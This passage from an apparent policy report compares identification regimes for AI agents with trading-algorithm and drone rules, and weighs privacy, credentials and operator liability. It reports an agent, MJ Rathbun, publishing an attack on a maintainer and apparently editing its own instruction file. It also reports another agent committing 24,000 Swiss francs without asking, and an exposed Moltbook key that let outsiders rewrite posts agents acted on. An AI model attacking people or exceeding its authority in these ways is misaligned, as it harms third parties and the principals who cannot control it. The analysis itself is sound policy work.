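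The rules separate "tech-savvy" investors, who write their own algorithms, from everyone else. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) from India's National Stock Exchange, other customers' algorithms must run on the broker's servers. Tech-savvy investors run theirs on their own machines, which need a fixed IP address that the broker has approved. These investors also need a personal access key and must log in with two-factor authentication. They may share a registered algorithm only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

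Investors must register a self-written algorithm with each exchange, through their broker, if it exceeds a set order rate. Business Standard's *NSE lays down new ground rules for retail algo trading* gives the threshold as 10 orders per second in each segment of an exchange, which the exchange can change by giving notice. Orders from a registered algorithm carry its own identifier, and the exchange can use a "kill switch" to stop that algorithm alone. Below the threshold, orders carry a standard tag that shows only that they came from a program, though the broker still knows whose account they came from.

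A limit of ten orders per second is generous, allowing 225,000 orders over a trading day of six and a quarter hours. Even the busy agent in the earlier estimate of computing needs writes only 10 tokens per second, and an order takes more than one token. An AI agent that reasons about each order would therefore stay far below the limit, and most such agents would trade under the standard tag.

SEBI took longer than planned to put the rules into force. It had set a start date of 1 August 2025, but the exchanges published their detailed instructions only on 22 July. SEBI first postponed the start to 1 October. On 30 September, SEBI (2025) reported that most brokers still needed more time, and gave them until 1 April 2026. Late brokers had to apply to register a product and at least one strategy by 31 October, finish registering their products and a few strategies by 30 November, and take part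 in a test session by 3 January. Brokers that missed these dates could not take on new private clients for this kind of trading from 5 January. This sanction is clever because it denies slow brokers new business without cutting off their existing customers.

Enforcement falls on brokers and doesn't require anyone to visit an investor's home or inspect a program. Under NSE's general tagging rules, the exchange checks algorithmic orders against its list of registered identifiers and sends each broker a file of mismatches at the end of the day. The penalty is ₹10,000 (roughly $110) a day for up to five instances, and ₹50,000 a day after that.

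The exception for people who write their own algorithms has already caused trouble. In November 2026, Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that the exchange had warned brokers and algorithm providers against classifying ordinary investors as tech-savvy. This classification is presumably attractive because it lets a provider's software run outside the broker's servers. Brokers must have each tech-savvy client sign an undertaking that the client is eligible and gives up use of the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic.

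A broker that fails to obtain the undertaking may have to pay a penalty of ₹5,000 per client, up to a maximum of ₹100,000. The penalty reaches the maximum at 20 clients, so a broker with 2,000 clients and no undertakings would pay ₹50 for each. A lighter rule for people who build their own agents would invite the same abuse, because a company could sell a finished agent to customers who falsely claim to have built it.

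It is hard to tell how many people the rules affect. SEBI's study *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) counts 15% of 8.42 million individual traders, or about 1.3 million people, as having used an algorithm in the year to March 2026. But that count includes customers whose positions were closed automatically by a broker's software at the end of the day, and the year ended just before the rules applied to every broker. Neither SEBI nor the exchange appears to have published how many self-written algorithms are registered or how many brokers have been fined. The system clearly operates, but outsiders cannot yet judge how well investors and brokers comply.

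Mint's *Sebi’s algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies* reports that the rules have led brokers to compete to offer their own algorithms. An executive at one of them, Kotak Securities, expects in-house algorithms to appeal to investors who are not tech-savvy and would rather rely on their broker than on an outside provider.

### Remote ID for American drones

A drone can take off without permission from an intermediary such as a broker, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on a signal from the drone itself, under a rule known as Remote ID (Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations). *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), quotes the FAA's description of Remote ID as a "digital license plate". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* similarly uses cars as a comparison for tying an agent to a person.

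The drone broadcasts an identification number, its position and its speed by radio signal, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up. The FAA keeps the owner's name in its registration database, which is generally closed to the public.

Operators can comply in three ways. They can fly a drone with built-in equipment, attach a separate transmitter, or fly without either in an area approved by the FAA. Built-in equipment can show the operator's location during the flight, while a separate transmitter shows only where the drone took off. Someone whose home-built drone lacks the equipment can use a transmitter or fly in an approved area, but only schools, colleges and FAA-recognised community organisations can request such an area.

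Whether a drone needs Remote ID depends on its weight and how its owner uses it. Remote ID applies to drones that need registration, and a drone weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less doesn't need registration if its owner flies it only under the rules for recreation. If the owner uses the same drone for business, it needs both registration and Remote ID.

The FAA issued the final rule in January 2021. Manufacturers had to build in the equipment from September 2022, and operators had to comply from September 2023. The FAA then allowed leniency until 16 March 2024 because many operators might find compliance difficult or impossible.

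Putting the duty on manufacturers first was sensible. A careless buyer of a new drone complies without having heard of the rule, and a default label in agent software would have the same advantage. But turning off a drone's identification signal requires tampering with the device, which is harder than switching off a software label.

### Why police could not use the signal

GAO audited how police use Remote ID, but did not measure what share of drones transmit it. GAO interviewed representatives of 23 police and drone groups, too few to generalise from, but their answers were consistent. State, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. One local agency thought it could help but did not know how to use it in practice. GAO added in a separate article that some forces may also lack the equipment to read the signal.

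Officers who obtained a drone's number could not look up its owner. They had to ask one of the FAA's law-enforcement agents, who also helped with drug-smuggling cases. There were 25 of these agents nationwide in January 2024. The FAA estimated the American fleet at about 2.4 million drones at the end of 2022, or nearly 97,000 for each agent.

The agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven police agencies that GAO asked said relying on them would significantly delay a response. Officials at one large city force had expected to search the database directly once the operators' deadline passed, but then found they could not.

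The FAA was preparing to give some 6,000 safety inspectors and technicians access to the database, but that would not have provided names in real time either. It was also building a connection that would let police search the records through an app that the Department of Homeland Security was developing. Neither agency had a timetable. The FAA could not begin testing the connection because the app did not exist yet, and Homeland Security had no planning documents for it.

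Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* reported, apparently in late 2024, that local police still could not access the database. The FAA told Fox News that it was working on giving them access.

Until September 2023, the FAA could share registered drone owners' details with police only in connection with its own enforcement work. It then changed its privacy notice to allow sharing for an investigation of any possible violation of law, though in practice the police still had to wait for the details.

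Another drawback of a radio signal is that it leaves no record unless somebody within range is recording it, so a victim who complains the next day may have no number to give the police. An exchange's record exists whether or not anyone was watching at the time. The FAA had first proposed that drones also report over the internet, for example through a mobile-phone network, but it dropped that part because it had not foreseen many of the difficulties.

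### The three regimes compared

| | EU order records | India's self-written algorithms | US Remote ID | Self-run agents today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the machine pass a gateway? | Yes, a member firm and a trading venue | Yes, a broker and an exchange | No | Only for some actions, such as bank transfers |
| Who can see the identity? | The venue holds it and gives it to regulators on request | The broker and the exchange hold it | Anyone in range sees a number; the FAA holds the name | Often nobody; some services know the account holder |
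| Where is the threshold? | None; the record covers every order | Registration above 10 orders per second; a tag on every order | Over 0.55 pounds, or any use beyond recreation | No general one |
| Who checks? | Venues, member firms and national regulators | Brokers and the exchange, with daily reports | Police and the FAA, case by case | Each service, if it chooses |

Having a gateway that controls access seems to matter more than how much information the identifier carries. A drone's Remote ID gives a number, a position and sometimes the operator's location, far more than India's standard tag for trading algorithms contains. But a drone flies just as well with its transmitter off, while an Indian investor cannot trade by program without a key from a broker who knows their name.

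A gateway also settles who does the checking. The exchange compares tags by computer and fines a broker it already deals with. Remote ID requires an officer with a receiver to be near the drone, and then someone at the FAA to answer a request. If self-run agents had carried registered numbers, Shambaugh, much like those police forces, would have had a number but nobody who could quickly match it to a name.

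### Where agents differ

An operator can copy an agent for free, and each copy can open an account under a new name on any site that does not check identities. Each extra drone, by contrast, costs money and exists in one place. A trading program is as easy to copy as an agent, but its owner gains much less by copying it, because every copy has to trade through an account and the broker knows whose account it is.

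National borders further weaken the comparison with AI agents. A foreign trader on an Indian exchange still has to go through a broker that SEBI can reach. If a non-EU company supplies an algorithm to a European investment firm, ESMA holds the European firm solely responsible. A drone over Texas is within reach of the Texas police. An AI agent's operator, however, might live in Leeds, rent a server in Singapore, and publish an attack on someone in Brazil through a web host in a fourth country. A British registration duty could cover that operator, but an operator in a country without such a duty could do the same to a British victim.

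AI agents, unlike trading programs, do not act through a single gateway. A trading program can do harm on an exchange only by sending orders, and every order has a price, a quantity and a time that fit into a standard record. An agent can send emails, change code, post comments and buy goods through services that keep different records or none. The identification rules used for trading algorithms therefore suit agents best at banks and payment firms, and worst in publishing.

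Agents also lack a simple measure of danger. Weight and speed are reasonable thresholds for drones and trading algorithms, because a heavier drone does more damage when it falls and a faster stream of orders can disturb a market more. But the agent MJ Rathbun caused harm with one article, and a single message can be enough to start a fraud. A limit on messages per second would catch a busy but harmless assistant before it caught an agent doing either of these. This is another reason to base any registration tiers on the kind of action an agent takes.

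Finally, Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID may help them separate registered drones from unregistered ones that could have a criminal purpose. An officer who can see a drone but receives no signal from it has a reason to look more closely, while a website operator has no such reason to suspect an unsigned request.

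## Privacy, anonymity and concentration of power

An agent's records can show what illness its owner has, whom they write to and how they spend their money, whereas a drone's identification signal shows where the drone flew. Critics of identification and logging duties argue that a personal agent's log amounts to a record of its owner's life. They add that duties on self-run agents would extend to homes and private machines, and that other people can demand, steal or misuse a record once it exists.

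### What a log reveals about its owner

Chan and colleagues largely accept the point about logs. They write that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agent is close to being information about the person. In an example from IAPP's *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI*, a user asks an agent to book a follow-up appointment with a doctor. The agent reads recent emails, sends the doctor's last message to an outside summarising service, and finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes. It then detects a clash with a union meeting and negotiates a new time with the attendees.

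One errand has produced a record of the owner's health and possible union ties, both of which have special protection under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The record also covers the doctor and the other people at the meeting, who never chose to use an agent. The terms of a logging duty would determine how much of this record is kept.

| Record | What it would hold for this errand | What a reader could learn |
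|---|---|---|
| Full log | The emails, the discharge note and the agent's steps | The diabetes, the union meeting and other people's messages |
| Action record | Recipients, tools and times | That the owner contacted a clinic and then some union members |
| Hashes | A fingerprint and time for each request | When the agent was active |
| Customer record | The owner's name and the size of any rented server | That the owner rents a server |

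The critics are right about full logs and mostly right about action records. A long list of recipients and times reveals a great deal, even without any content. Patrick Breyer's *Data retention ruling* quotes the EU's Court of Justice, which warned in a German case that phone and location records could reveal "habits of everyday life". But the critics' argument has little force against hashes or customer checks by cloud providers.

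### Homes, private machines and stored records

If operators were required to keep their own logs, officials could check compliance only by inspecting the machines in their homes. An identity check at a bank would not require a home inspection, and neither does China's advice to OpenClaw users, which is not enforced.

Identification rules can also indirectly reduce the privacy of people who run an open-weight model at home so that no company sees their prompts. If the rules make this too inconvenient and they move to a platform, the platform will see every instruction, document and tool call. They could lose more privacy this way than under a modest logging duty, even if the rules don't require any logging. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about cloud providers, arguing that so few companies dominate the market that monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much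 of society.

The danger from stored records is well documented. heise's *Czech Republic* reports that the Czech Supreme Court ruled against blanket storage of communications data in a case brought by a journalist, because the storage could have exposed confidential sources. But many records of agents are already kept without any legal duty, so a duty should be judged by how much it would add. Requiring logs to be kept for a year, instead of the 72 hours in Google's earlier terms, would put about 120 times as much of a customer's data at risk at any moment.

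Chan and colleagues reply that duties can be limited to risky actions and large deployments. Investigators would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator, before seeing records that identify someone. The US futures regulator already collects identifying details only from traders above a certain size. For self-run agents, Chan and colleagues would prioritize dangerous tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and business use over personal use.

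This reply answers most of the privacy argument, since someone whose agent sorts email would have no duties. But the narrow duty would also not cover the agent MJ Rathbun, a single personal agent with no dangerous tools. And a regulator that could change a threshold by giving notice, as India's stock exchange can, could gradually extend the duty to everyone.

### Where the household exemption stops

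The GDPR does not apply when a person handles personal data purely for personal or household purposes. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance *What is the household exemption?*, the exemption ends when the person uses the data for professional or commercial activity or makes it public.

The EU's Court of Justice set these limits in cases about an older directive with the same exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer because she had put details about her colleagues on a public web page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held the same for a man whose home security camera also filmed the street, although he was protecting his family. In 2018, it reached the same result for Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes about the people they visited.

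None of these cases involved an AI agent, but *Lindqvist* applies fairly directly to online publishing. The exemption covers a hobbyist in Lyon whose agent only reads the hobbyist's own email, but not one whose agent publishes articles about named people. *Ryneš* suggests that keeping the computer at home makes no difference. *OpenClaw data privacy*, a guide from the hosting company LumaDock, says that anyone who runs OpenClaw themselves is the data controller, the party legally responsible for the data. That is true of a freelance translator who handles clients' letters, but too broad for purely private use.

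Outside the exemption, the GDPR already contains a kind of identification duty. A controller who collects data about someone from sources other than that person must normally tell them who the controller is within a month. If the GDPR had applied to MJ Rathbun's operator, the operator would probably have had to give Scott Shambaugh a name and contact details, unless an exception for journalism or free expression applied. This duty can cover published attacks, but European law has no good way to enforce it against someone who hides.

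The exemption limits only the GDPR, so it would not stop lawmakers from passing a separate logging law for private agents, though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights might. The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed a position on simplifying data-protection and privacy rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

### EU rulings on general data retention

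A law that made every model host keep every customer's logs would resemble the EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive, which made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. The Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) because it required "mass, indiscriminate" retention (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). National versions followed, and the court ruled against general retention again in later cases, including *SpaceNet* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). These rulings concerned records of who communicated with whom, when and where. An agent's prompts also reveal the content, so a duty to keep them would probably face a stricter test.

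The closest ruling is *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It dealt mainly with telecoms companies, but the court also held that the GDPR and the Charter prevent a country from requiring hosting companies to keep personal data about all their users indiscriminately. The court did not consider companies that host AI models, but they would have a good argument that the same reasoning protects their customers.

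The EU's Court of Justice has become more flexible about data retention since its 2020 judgment. In a 2024 case about online piracy, it held that general retention of IP addresses is not always a serious interference with privacy, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*. In *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, the digital-rights group EDRi criticises the ruling as a retreat from the 2020 judgment.

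On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU, proposed going further. According to the court's summary, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let countries require general retention of traffic and location data if companies kept the different categories in genuinely watertight separation, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's private life. He thinks a Belgian law fails this test. Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* notes that the court need not follow him.

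His test would suit a rule that stores operators' names separately from their agents' actions, but not a complete agent log, which is useful to investigators because it combines messages, recipients, times and purchases.

Many governments want more data retention. Root.cz's *Uchovávání dat o síťovém provozu v EU opět na scéně* describes a plan, discussed by an EU working group in September 2025, to extend it to hosting, cloud storage, payment and VPN services. Most countries wanted the data kept for at least a year. That would help investigators trace self-run agents on rented servers or behind a VPN, but it would also create records about everyone else who uses those services. The European Commission had planned its own proposal for early 2026, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*. No such measure appears to have become law yet.

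### Anonymous speech and compelled disclosure in the United States

American constitutional law strongly protects anonymous speakers. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a penalty for handing out unsigned campaign leaflets and called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), it rejected a village's rule requiring a permit to promote a cause door to door. A law requiring people to register their names before an agent could post political comments would closely resemble both restrictions.

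Courts have still upheld some disclosure rules, including laws that make political advertisers and donors identify themselves, and states may require businesses to include plain factual statements in their advertising. A duty to label the translator's sales emails as AI-written would probably be lawful on that basis. A label also reduces anonymity much less than a name does, since it does not reveal whose agent wrote the message.

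A register of people who run AI agents might be unconstitutional even if the government kept it secret. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors, although the state had promised confidentiality, in part because California was collecting far more names than it used in investigations. The same reasoning would count heavily against a register of everyone who runs an agent, but less against one limited to agents that move money.

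Someone defamed by an anonymous post can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a website to reveal who wrote it. State courts in New Jersey (*Dendrite*, 2001) and Delaware (*Cahill*, 2005) required plaintiffs to first try to notify the author and produce evidence for their claim. New York's crawler bill would let publishers skip these requirements.

Appeals courts held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that source code can be protected speech. These rulings help people who publish agent software more than people who run it. But the *Corley* court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Courts have not settled whether an agent's words count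 as its operator's speech.

| Ruling | What it concerned | How it applies to self-run agents |
|---|---|---|
| *Lindqvist* | A personal web page | Fairly directly, when an agent publishes personal data |
| *Ryneš* | A home security camera | By analogy |
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, *SpaceNet* | Telecoms records | By analogy |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Telecoms and hosting companies | Directly to web hosts; by analogy to model hosts |
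| *McIntyre*, *Watchtower*, *Bonta* | Leaflets, doorstep visits and donor lists | By analogy |
| *Dendrite*, *Cahill* | Anonymous posts by people | Directly if the operator dictated the post; otherwise by analogy |
| *Junger*, *Corley* | Publishing source code | They concern software, but not the running of an agent |

### A pseudonym that a court can open

Credentials are a compromise between publishing an operator's name and having no name. For example, a code-hosting site might want every agent to have a traceable owner, while a hobbyist in Lyon wants to stay anonymous on the site.

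1. The hobbyist shows an identity card to an issuer, such as a bank. The issuer records the hobbyist's name beside the number 4821 and signs a credential that contains only the number.
2. The agent presents the credential. The site checks the signature and notes that the account "maple" belongs to number 4821.
3. The agent publishes a false accusation against a volunteer, who takes evidence of this to a judge.
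4. The judge orders the site to disclose the number and the issuer to disclose the name.

The weakness is that no technical safeguard prevents the issuer and the site from bypassing the judge. They can collude to identify the hobbyist by comparing their lists, and a thief who copies both lists can do the same. Two sites can also match the number to learn that the same person has an account on each.

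A zero-knowledge proof prevents this. *AI Identity* defines it as a way to prove a statement, such as "I hold a valid credential", without revealing the data behind it. In one common design, the hobbyist's device holds a secret that the issuer signs without seeing. For each site, the device computes

*pseudonym = hash(secret, name of the site)*

and proves that the pseudonym comes from a signed secret. The code-hosting site might see 9f3a and a forum c071, and neither matches anything on the issuer's list. The same site always sees the same pseudonym, so it can ban the hobbyist for good. *Binding Agent ID* describes a similar technique for finance, which lets customers prove that they have passed an identity check or are not under sanctions without showing their personal details.

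But if the issuer and the site can learn nothing by comparing their records, the judge can't learn anything from those records either. To make tracing possible again, designers can attach the hobbyist's encrypted name and split the key among, say, five institutions, so that any three can decrypt the name together. This is safer than trusting one issuer, although a government might appoint all five institutions.

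| Design | If the issuer and site collude | If a judge orders a trace |
|---|---|---|
| One number used everywhere | They can identify the operator | It works |
| Zero-knowledge proof with a pseudonym for each site | They learn nothing | It fails |
| The same, plus an encrypted name and a divided key | They learn nothing unless enough key holders help | It works if enough key holders cooperate |

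*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that instead divides the information between two government agencies. The system is designed for agents that people run on their own devices or cloud servers. The Ministry of Public Security verifies the owner and gives the State Information Center a reference number. The Center links that number to the agent without learning the owner's name, and the ministry never learns about the agent. Websites see only proof that a verified person is behind the agent. Most of the researchers work for organisations involved in the system, and they wrote the paper before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026.

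This protects owners from websites, and from a thief or corrupt official at one agency, but not from the state. He and colleagues concede that an authority able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, that the owner is not told, and that no oversight body can currently combine the agencies' logs to check for abuse. A trace may also lead to the wrong person, because an operator can pay somebody else to register. He and colleagues hold that a country should not use such a system if its courts cannot restrain the tracing authority, but they do not judge whether China meets that condition.

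### Proving that there is a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes using untraceable pseudonyms to show only that a real person is behind an account. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, after a check with an offline element, such as an in-person visit or a passport. Having several issuers would give people a choice while still limiting each person to a few credentials.

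A personhood credential proves that a human verified an account, but it doesn't reveal whether that person later lets an agent run it. It does limit how many accounts one person can verify, so a scammer who wants a thousand verified accounts needs many other people's credentials. Adler and colleagues also suggest letting people openly delegate their credential to an agent. A site could then confirm that a real person had authorized the agent, and suspend that person if the agent did harm.

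Personhood credentials do not tell a victim whom to sue, as their proponents acknowledge. GitHub could have used them to keep MJ Rathbun's operator from opening another account, but Shambaugh would still not have known the operator's name.

Even a voluntary credential puts pressure on people who don't want one. Adler and colleagues expect that operators with nothing to hide will verify their agents, which would make everyone else look suspicious. About 850 million people have no official identification, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents.

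The best-known deployment is AgentKit, a toolkit for delegating a person's World ID to agents. World, an identity company co-founded by Sam Altman, launched it in March 2026 (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). To show why it is needed, World cites Moltbook, where a few people used large numbers of agents to distort engagement figures (Biometric Update, *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*). With AgentKit, a site can tell that several agents belong to one person and set limits per person instead of per agent (U.Today, *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents*).

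The highest level of verification requires an iris scan on World's own device, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that World has since widened access, and Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that in October it introduced tools for banks that include agent verification. The websites learn very little about the person, who still has to trust World with a scan of their eye. Adler and colleagues note that some governments restricted the company's data collection under its earlier name, Worldcoin, though some later lifted the restrictions.

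### If services admit only approved agents

A site that accepted only World ID would give one company a say over whose agents may enter. More broadly, banks, shops and websites might admit only agents from approved firms. A home-built agent would then be useless for much of daily life, however well it behaved, and its owner would have to switch to an approved one. Chan and colleagues warn that the approved firms might log far more than necessary or serve some users badly, such as speakers of a language with little training data. If there were only a few such firms, a fault at one would affect many people.

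So far this is mostly a forecast. None of the bills on disclosure requires services to admit only approved firms' agents, and self-run agents can still use most ordinary web pages. But Visa's and Mastercard's schemes register companies that offer agents, not individuals who run their own. Technical standards could also exclude these individuals. *AI Identity* describes a framework that includes a fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. A service that accepted only the fingerprints of well-known models would reject every model fine-tuned at home.

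Lawmakers can avoid much of this by basing identification on who is responsible for an agent instead of which company made it. An issuer could then give the hobbyist a free credential that works with any model. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of services that require identifiers and starting with voluntary standards.

A public issuer can concentrate power too. In the Chinese system, agents can reach the identity service only through a connector that the State Information Center supplies and owners install on their own machines. Registration is voluntary under current law, but He and colleagues expect growing pressure to register as more services require it.

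### What anonymity costs the people agents harm

Privacy was at stake on both sides of the MJ Rathbun case, since the agent searched through Shambaugh's past while its operator stayed anonymous. He et al. argue that someone can monitor an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have no one to sue or prosecute. Shambaugh was in this position, because he had a record of almost everything the agent did in public but did not know who operated it.

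Even with a traceable credential, Shambaugh might not have learned the operator's name. American courts protect harsh opinions, and calling a maintainer a hypocrite or a gatekeeper is mostly opinion. To get the name, he would have needed evidence of a false statement of fact or some other legal wrong, just as he would if a person had written the article. The case for tracing is much stronger in fraud, where the victim has a clear legal claim and the Constitution doesn't protect the lie.

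A register would also hold the names of many innocent people. If 10 million people had to obtain a traceable credential before their agents could post, and courts ordered 500 traces a year, the issuer would hold 20,000 names for every one it disclosed that year. If each person's credential carried the same number on every site, a thief who copied the issuer's and the sites' records could expose all 10 million. If the names were encrypted and the key divided among several holders, the thief would also have to break into several of those holders' systems.

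Identity checks are easiest to justify for payments, where fraud does serious damage. For publishing, it makes more sense to keep credentials optional and let courts unmask operators when a victim has evidence. This leaves some victims without a remedy, but a compulsory credential would not help many of them, because an evasive operator could still publish elsewhere.

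## Liability, release duties and other alternatives

If credentials stay optional for agents that publish, some victims will never learn who harmed them. Governments have other tools, from lawsuits against operators to changes to a model before anyone can download it. These tools are useful against harm from self-run agents mainly if they work when the operator is unknown.

### Three rules for operator liability

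A court could make an operator pay under any of three rules. Negligence applies if the operator took too little care. Strict liability applies even to a careful operator if the agent caused the harm. A third rule would treat the agent like an employee and make the operator pay, as an employer does, for wrongs the agent commits in the course of its work.

Suppose a freelance translator's agent emails one client's confidential contract to another client.

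| Rule | What the injured client must prove | Does the translator pay? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that led to a foreseeable loss | Probably, if the agent could open every client's files and nobody checked its emails | An agent's mistakes can be hard to foresee |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the loss | Yes | Careful and careless operators pay the same |
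| Responsibility as for an employee | The agent caused the loss while doing its work | Yes, because emailing clients is its job | The translator can argue that the agent had left its task |

Legal scholars disagree about how well negligence law fits AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and its user can't foresee all of them. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that autonomy also makes it unclear how much care an operator owes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues instead that courts already have the basic tools, because manufacturers are liable for defects and users for careless use.

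The disagreement depends partly on what an operator has to foresee. Few people could have predicted that an agent would attack Scott Shambaugh over a rejected code change. But an operator who lets an agent publish unsupervised can foresee that it may eventually publish something harmful about somebody. Each reported incident makes it easier to prove that an operator could have foreseen this.

The MJ Rathbun case also shows what careless supervision might look like. Shambaugh considers whether the operator wrote the agent's combative instructions or the agent added them while editing its own SOUL.md file. The operator claimed not to know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared. That is a poor defence to negligence, because OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit it, so a careful operator would check for changes. The negligence claim would be stronger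 still for the days after the attack, when the operator knew about it and kept the agent running.

Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that the operator was negligent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that operators who bear full liability will control their agents tightly and so limit what they can do. For agents that write to strangers or spend money, tighter control is arguably the purpose of the rule. Strict liability is harsher on operators when an outsider interferes with their agents. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes how Moltbook, a social network for agents, left a database key exposed. Anyone with the key could rewrite posts that thousands of agents were reading and acting on. If a rewritten post led an agent to do harm, its operator would have a defence to negligence but perhaps none to strict liability.

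California has taken a smaller step with its law AB 316. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

The employee rule can only be an analogy, because an agent is not a legal person and can't consent to a job. Yao develops the analogy in detail, with a result that would often help operators. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, because Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose the means. A person who hires a contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs, so Yao would shift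 liability towards whoever built an agent that could make such a commitment without asking. If an agent abandons its task altogether, Yao would end the user's liability and hold the developer strictly liable.

This makes sense when a company sells the finished agent. With OpenClaw, the developer may be a group of volunteers, while the operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and grants the permissions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Yao's discussion of the MJ Rathbun case partly avoids this problem by making the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

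Kolt would ask who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to put it right. The operator of a self-run agent is usually best placed to prevent harm, but a hobbyist often can't afford to compensate for it.

### Why a lawsuit still needs a name

All three rules fail if the victim can't find the operator. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing €10,000 of harm to a stranger, and supervision worth €200 of the operator's time would cut that chance to 1%. Supervision prevents an average of €400 of harm, so it is worth doing. Under strict liability, an operator who thinks only of money will do it if

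*chance of being identified × €400 > €200,*

which requires a chance above 50%. If victims can identify only one operator in ten, supervision saves the operator just €40. Courts could make up the difference by awarding more than five times the loss, but many hobbyists could not pay €50,000.

Getting evidence is also a problem. Yao wants courts to reconstruct what happened from the agent's interaction log, and expects a case like MJ Rathbun's to involve configuration files, scheduled tasks and records of switches between models. The operator holds most of these, so a victim needs to know who the operator is before asking for them.

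Victims could sue a company or developer instead. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two kinds of claim against developers, one for defective products and one to take away unjust profits. Neither is promising against volunteer developers, who have little profit to take and are largely exempt from new European rules on defective software.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable. The recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, treat providers of AI systems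 as manufacturers but exclude "the mere source code of software". A company that sold a ready-made assistant based on OpenClaw would therefore be a much better target for a claim than the OpenClaw project. Even then, the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not damage to reputation.

Outside product liability, the EU has left most AI liability rules to national law. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on treating software as a product.

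Under the EU directive, distributors, and in some circumstances online platforms, can become liable if they fail to identify their supplier or a responsible business in the EU within a month. A similar rule for web hosts would give them a strong reason to know who their customers are. But it would also make them collect the names of many innocent people, and operators trying to avoid identification could move to hosts abroad.

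### A discount for identifiers and logs

Chan and colleagues suggest using liability to encourage identification, instead of requiring services to refuse unmarked agents. When deciding how much an operator owes, the law could consider whether the operator used identifiers and other visibility measures. They compare this to American health-privacy law, under which following recognised standards can reduce fines, and to a 2023 US proposal to protect companies from private lawsuits if they follow good cybersecurity practice.

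A court could, for example, presume that an operator with a traceable identifier and complete logs had been careful, or cap the damages it owes. Conversely, under Yao's proposal, missing or self-serving logs would count against whoever controlled the logging, which for a self-run agent is usually the operator.

The difficulty is that an identifier also makes its owner easier to sue. In the earlier example, an unsupervised agent causes an average of €500 of harm a year. An anonymous operator with a one-in-ten chance of being found expects to pay €50. With a traceable identifier, the same operator expects to pay the full €500, less the discount. The identifier saves money only if

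*discount > 1 − chance of being identified without it,*

so this operator would need a discount of more than 90%, which would leave victims with almost nothing.

The translator's clients already know who they are dealing with, so any discount is a gain for the translator. The proposal would therefore mainly encourage businesses to keep better logs. A modest discount for them would be reasonable, as long as the logs include some record the business can't alter, such as one kept by a model host. Otherwise an operator could earn the discount with a log that omits the harmful step.

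### Insurance and deposits

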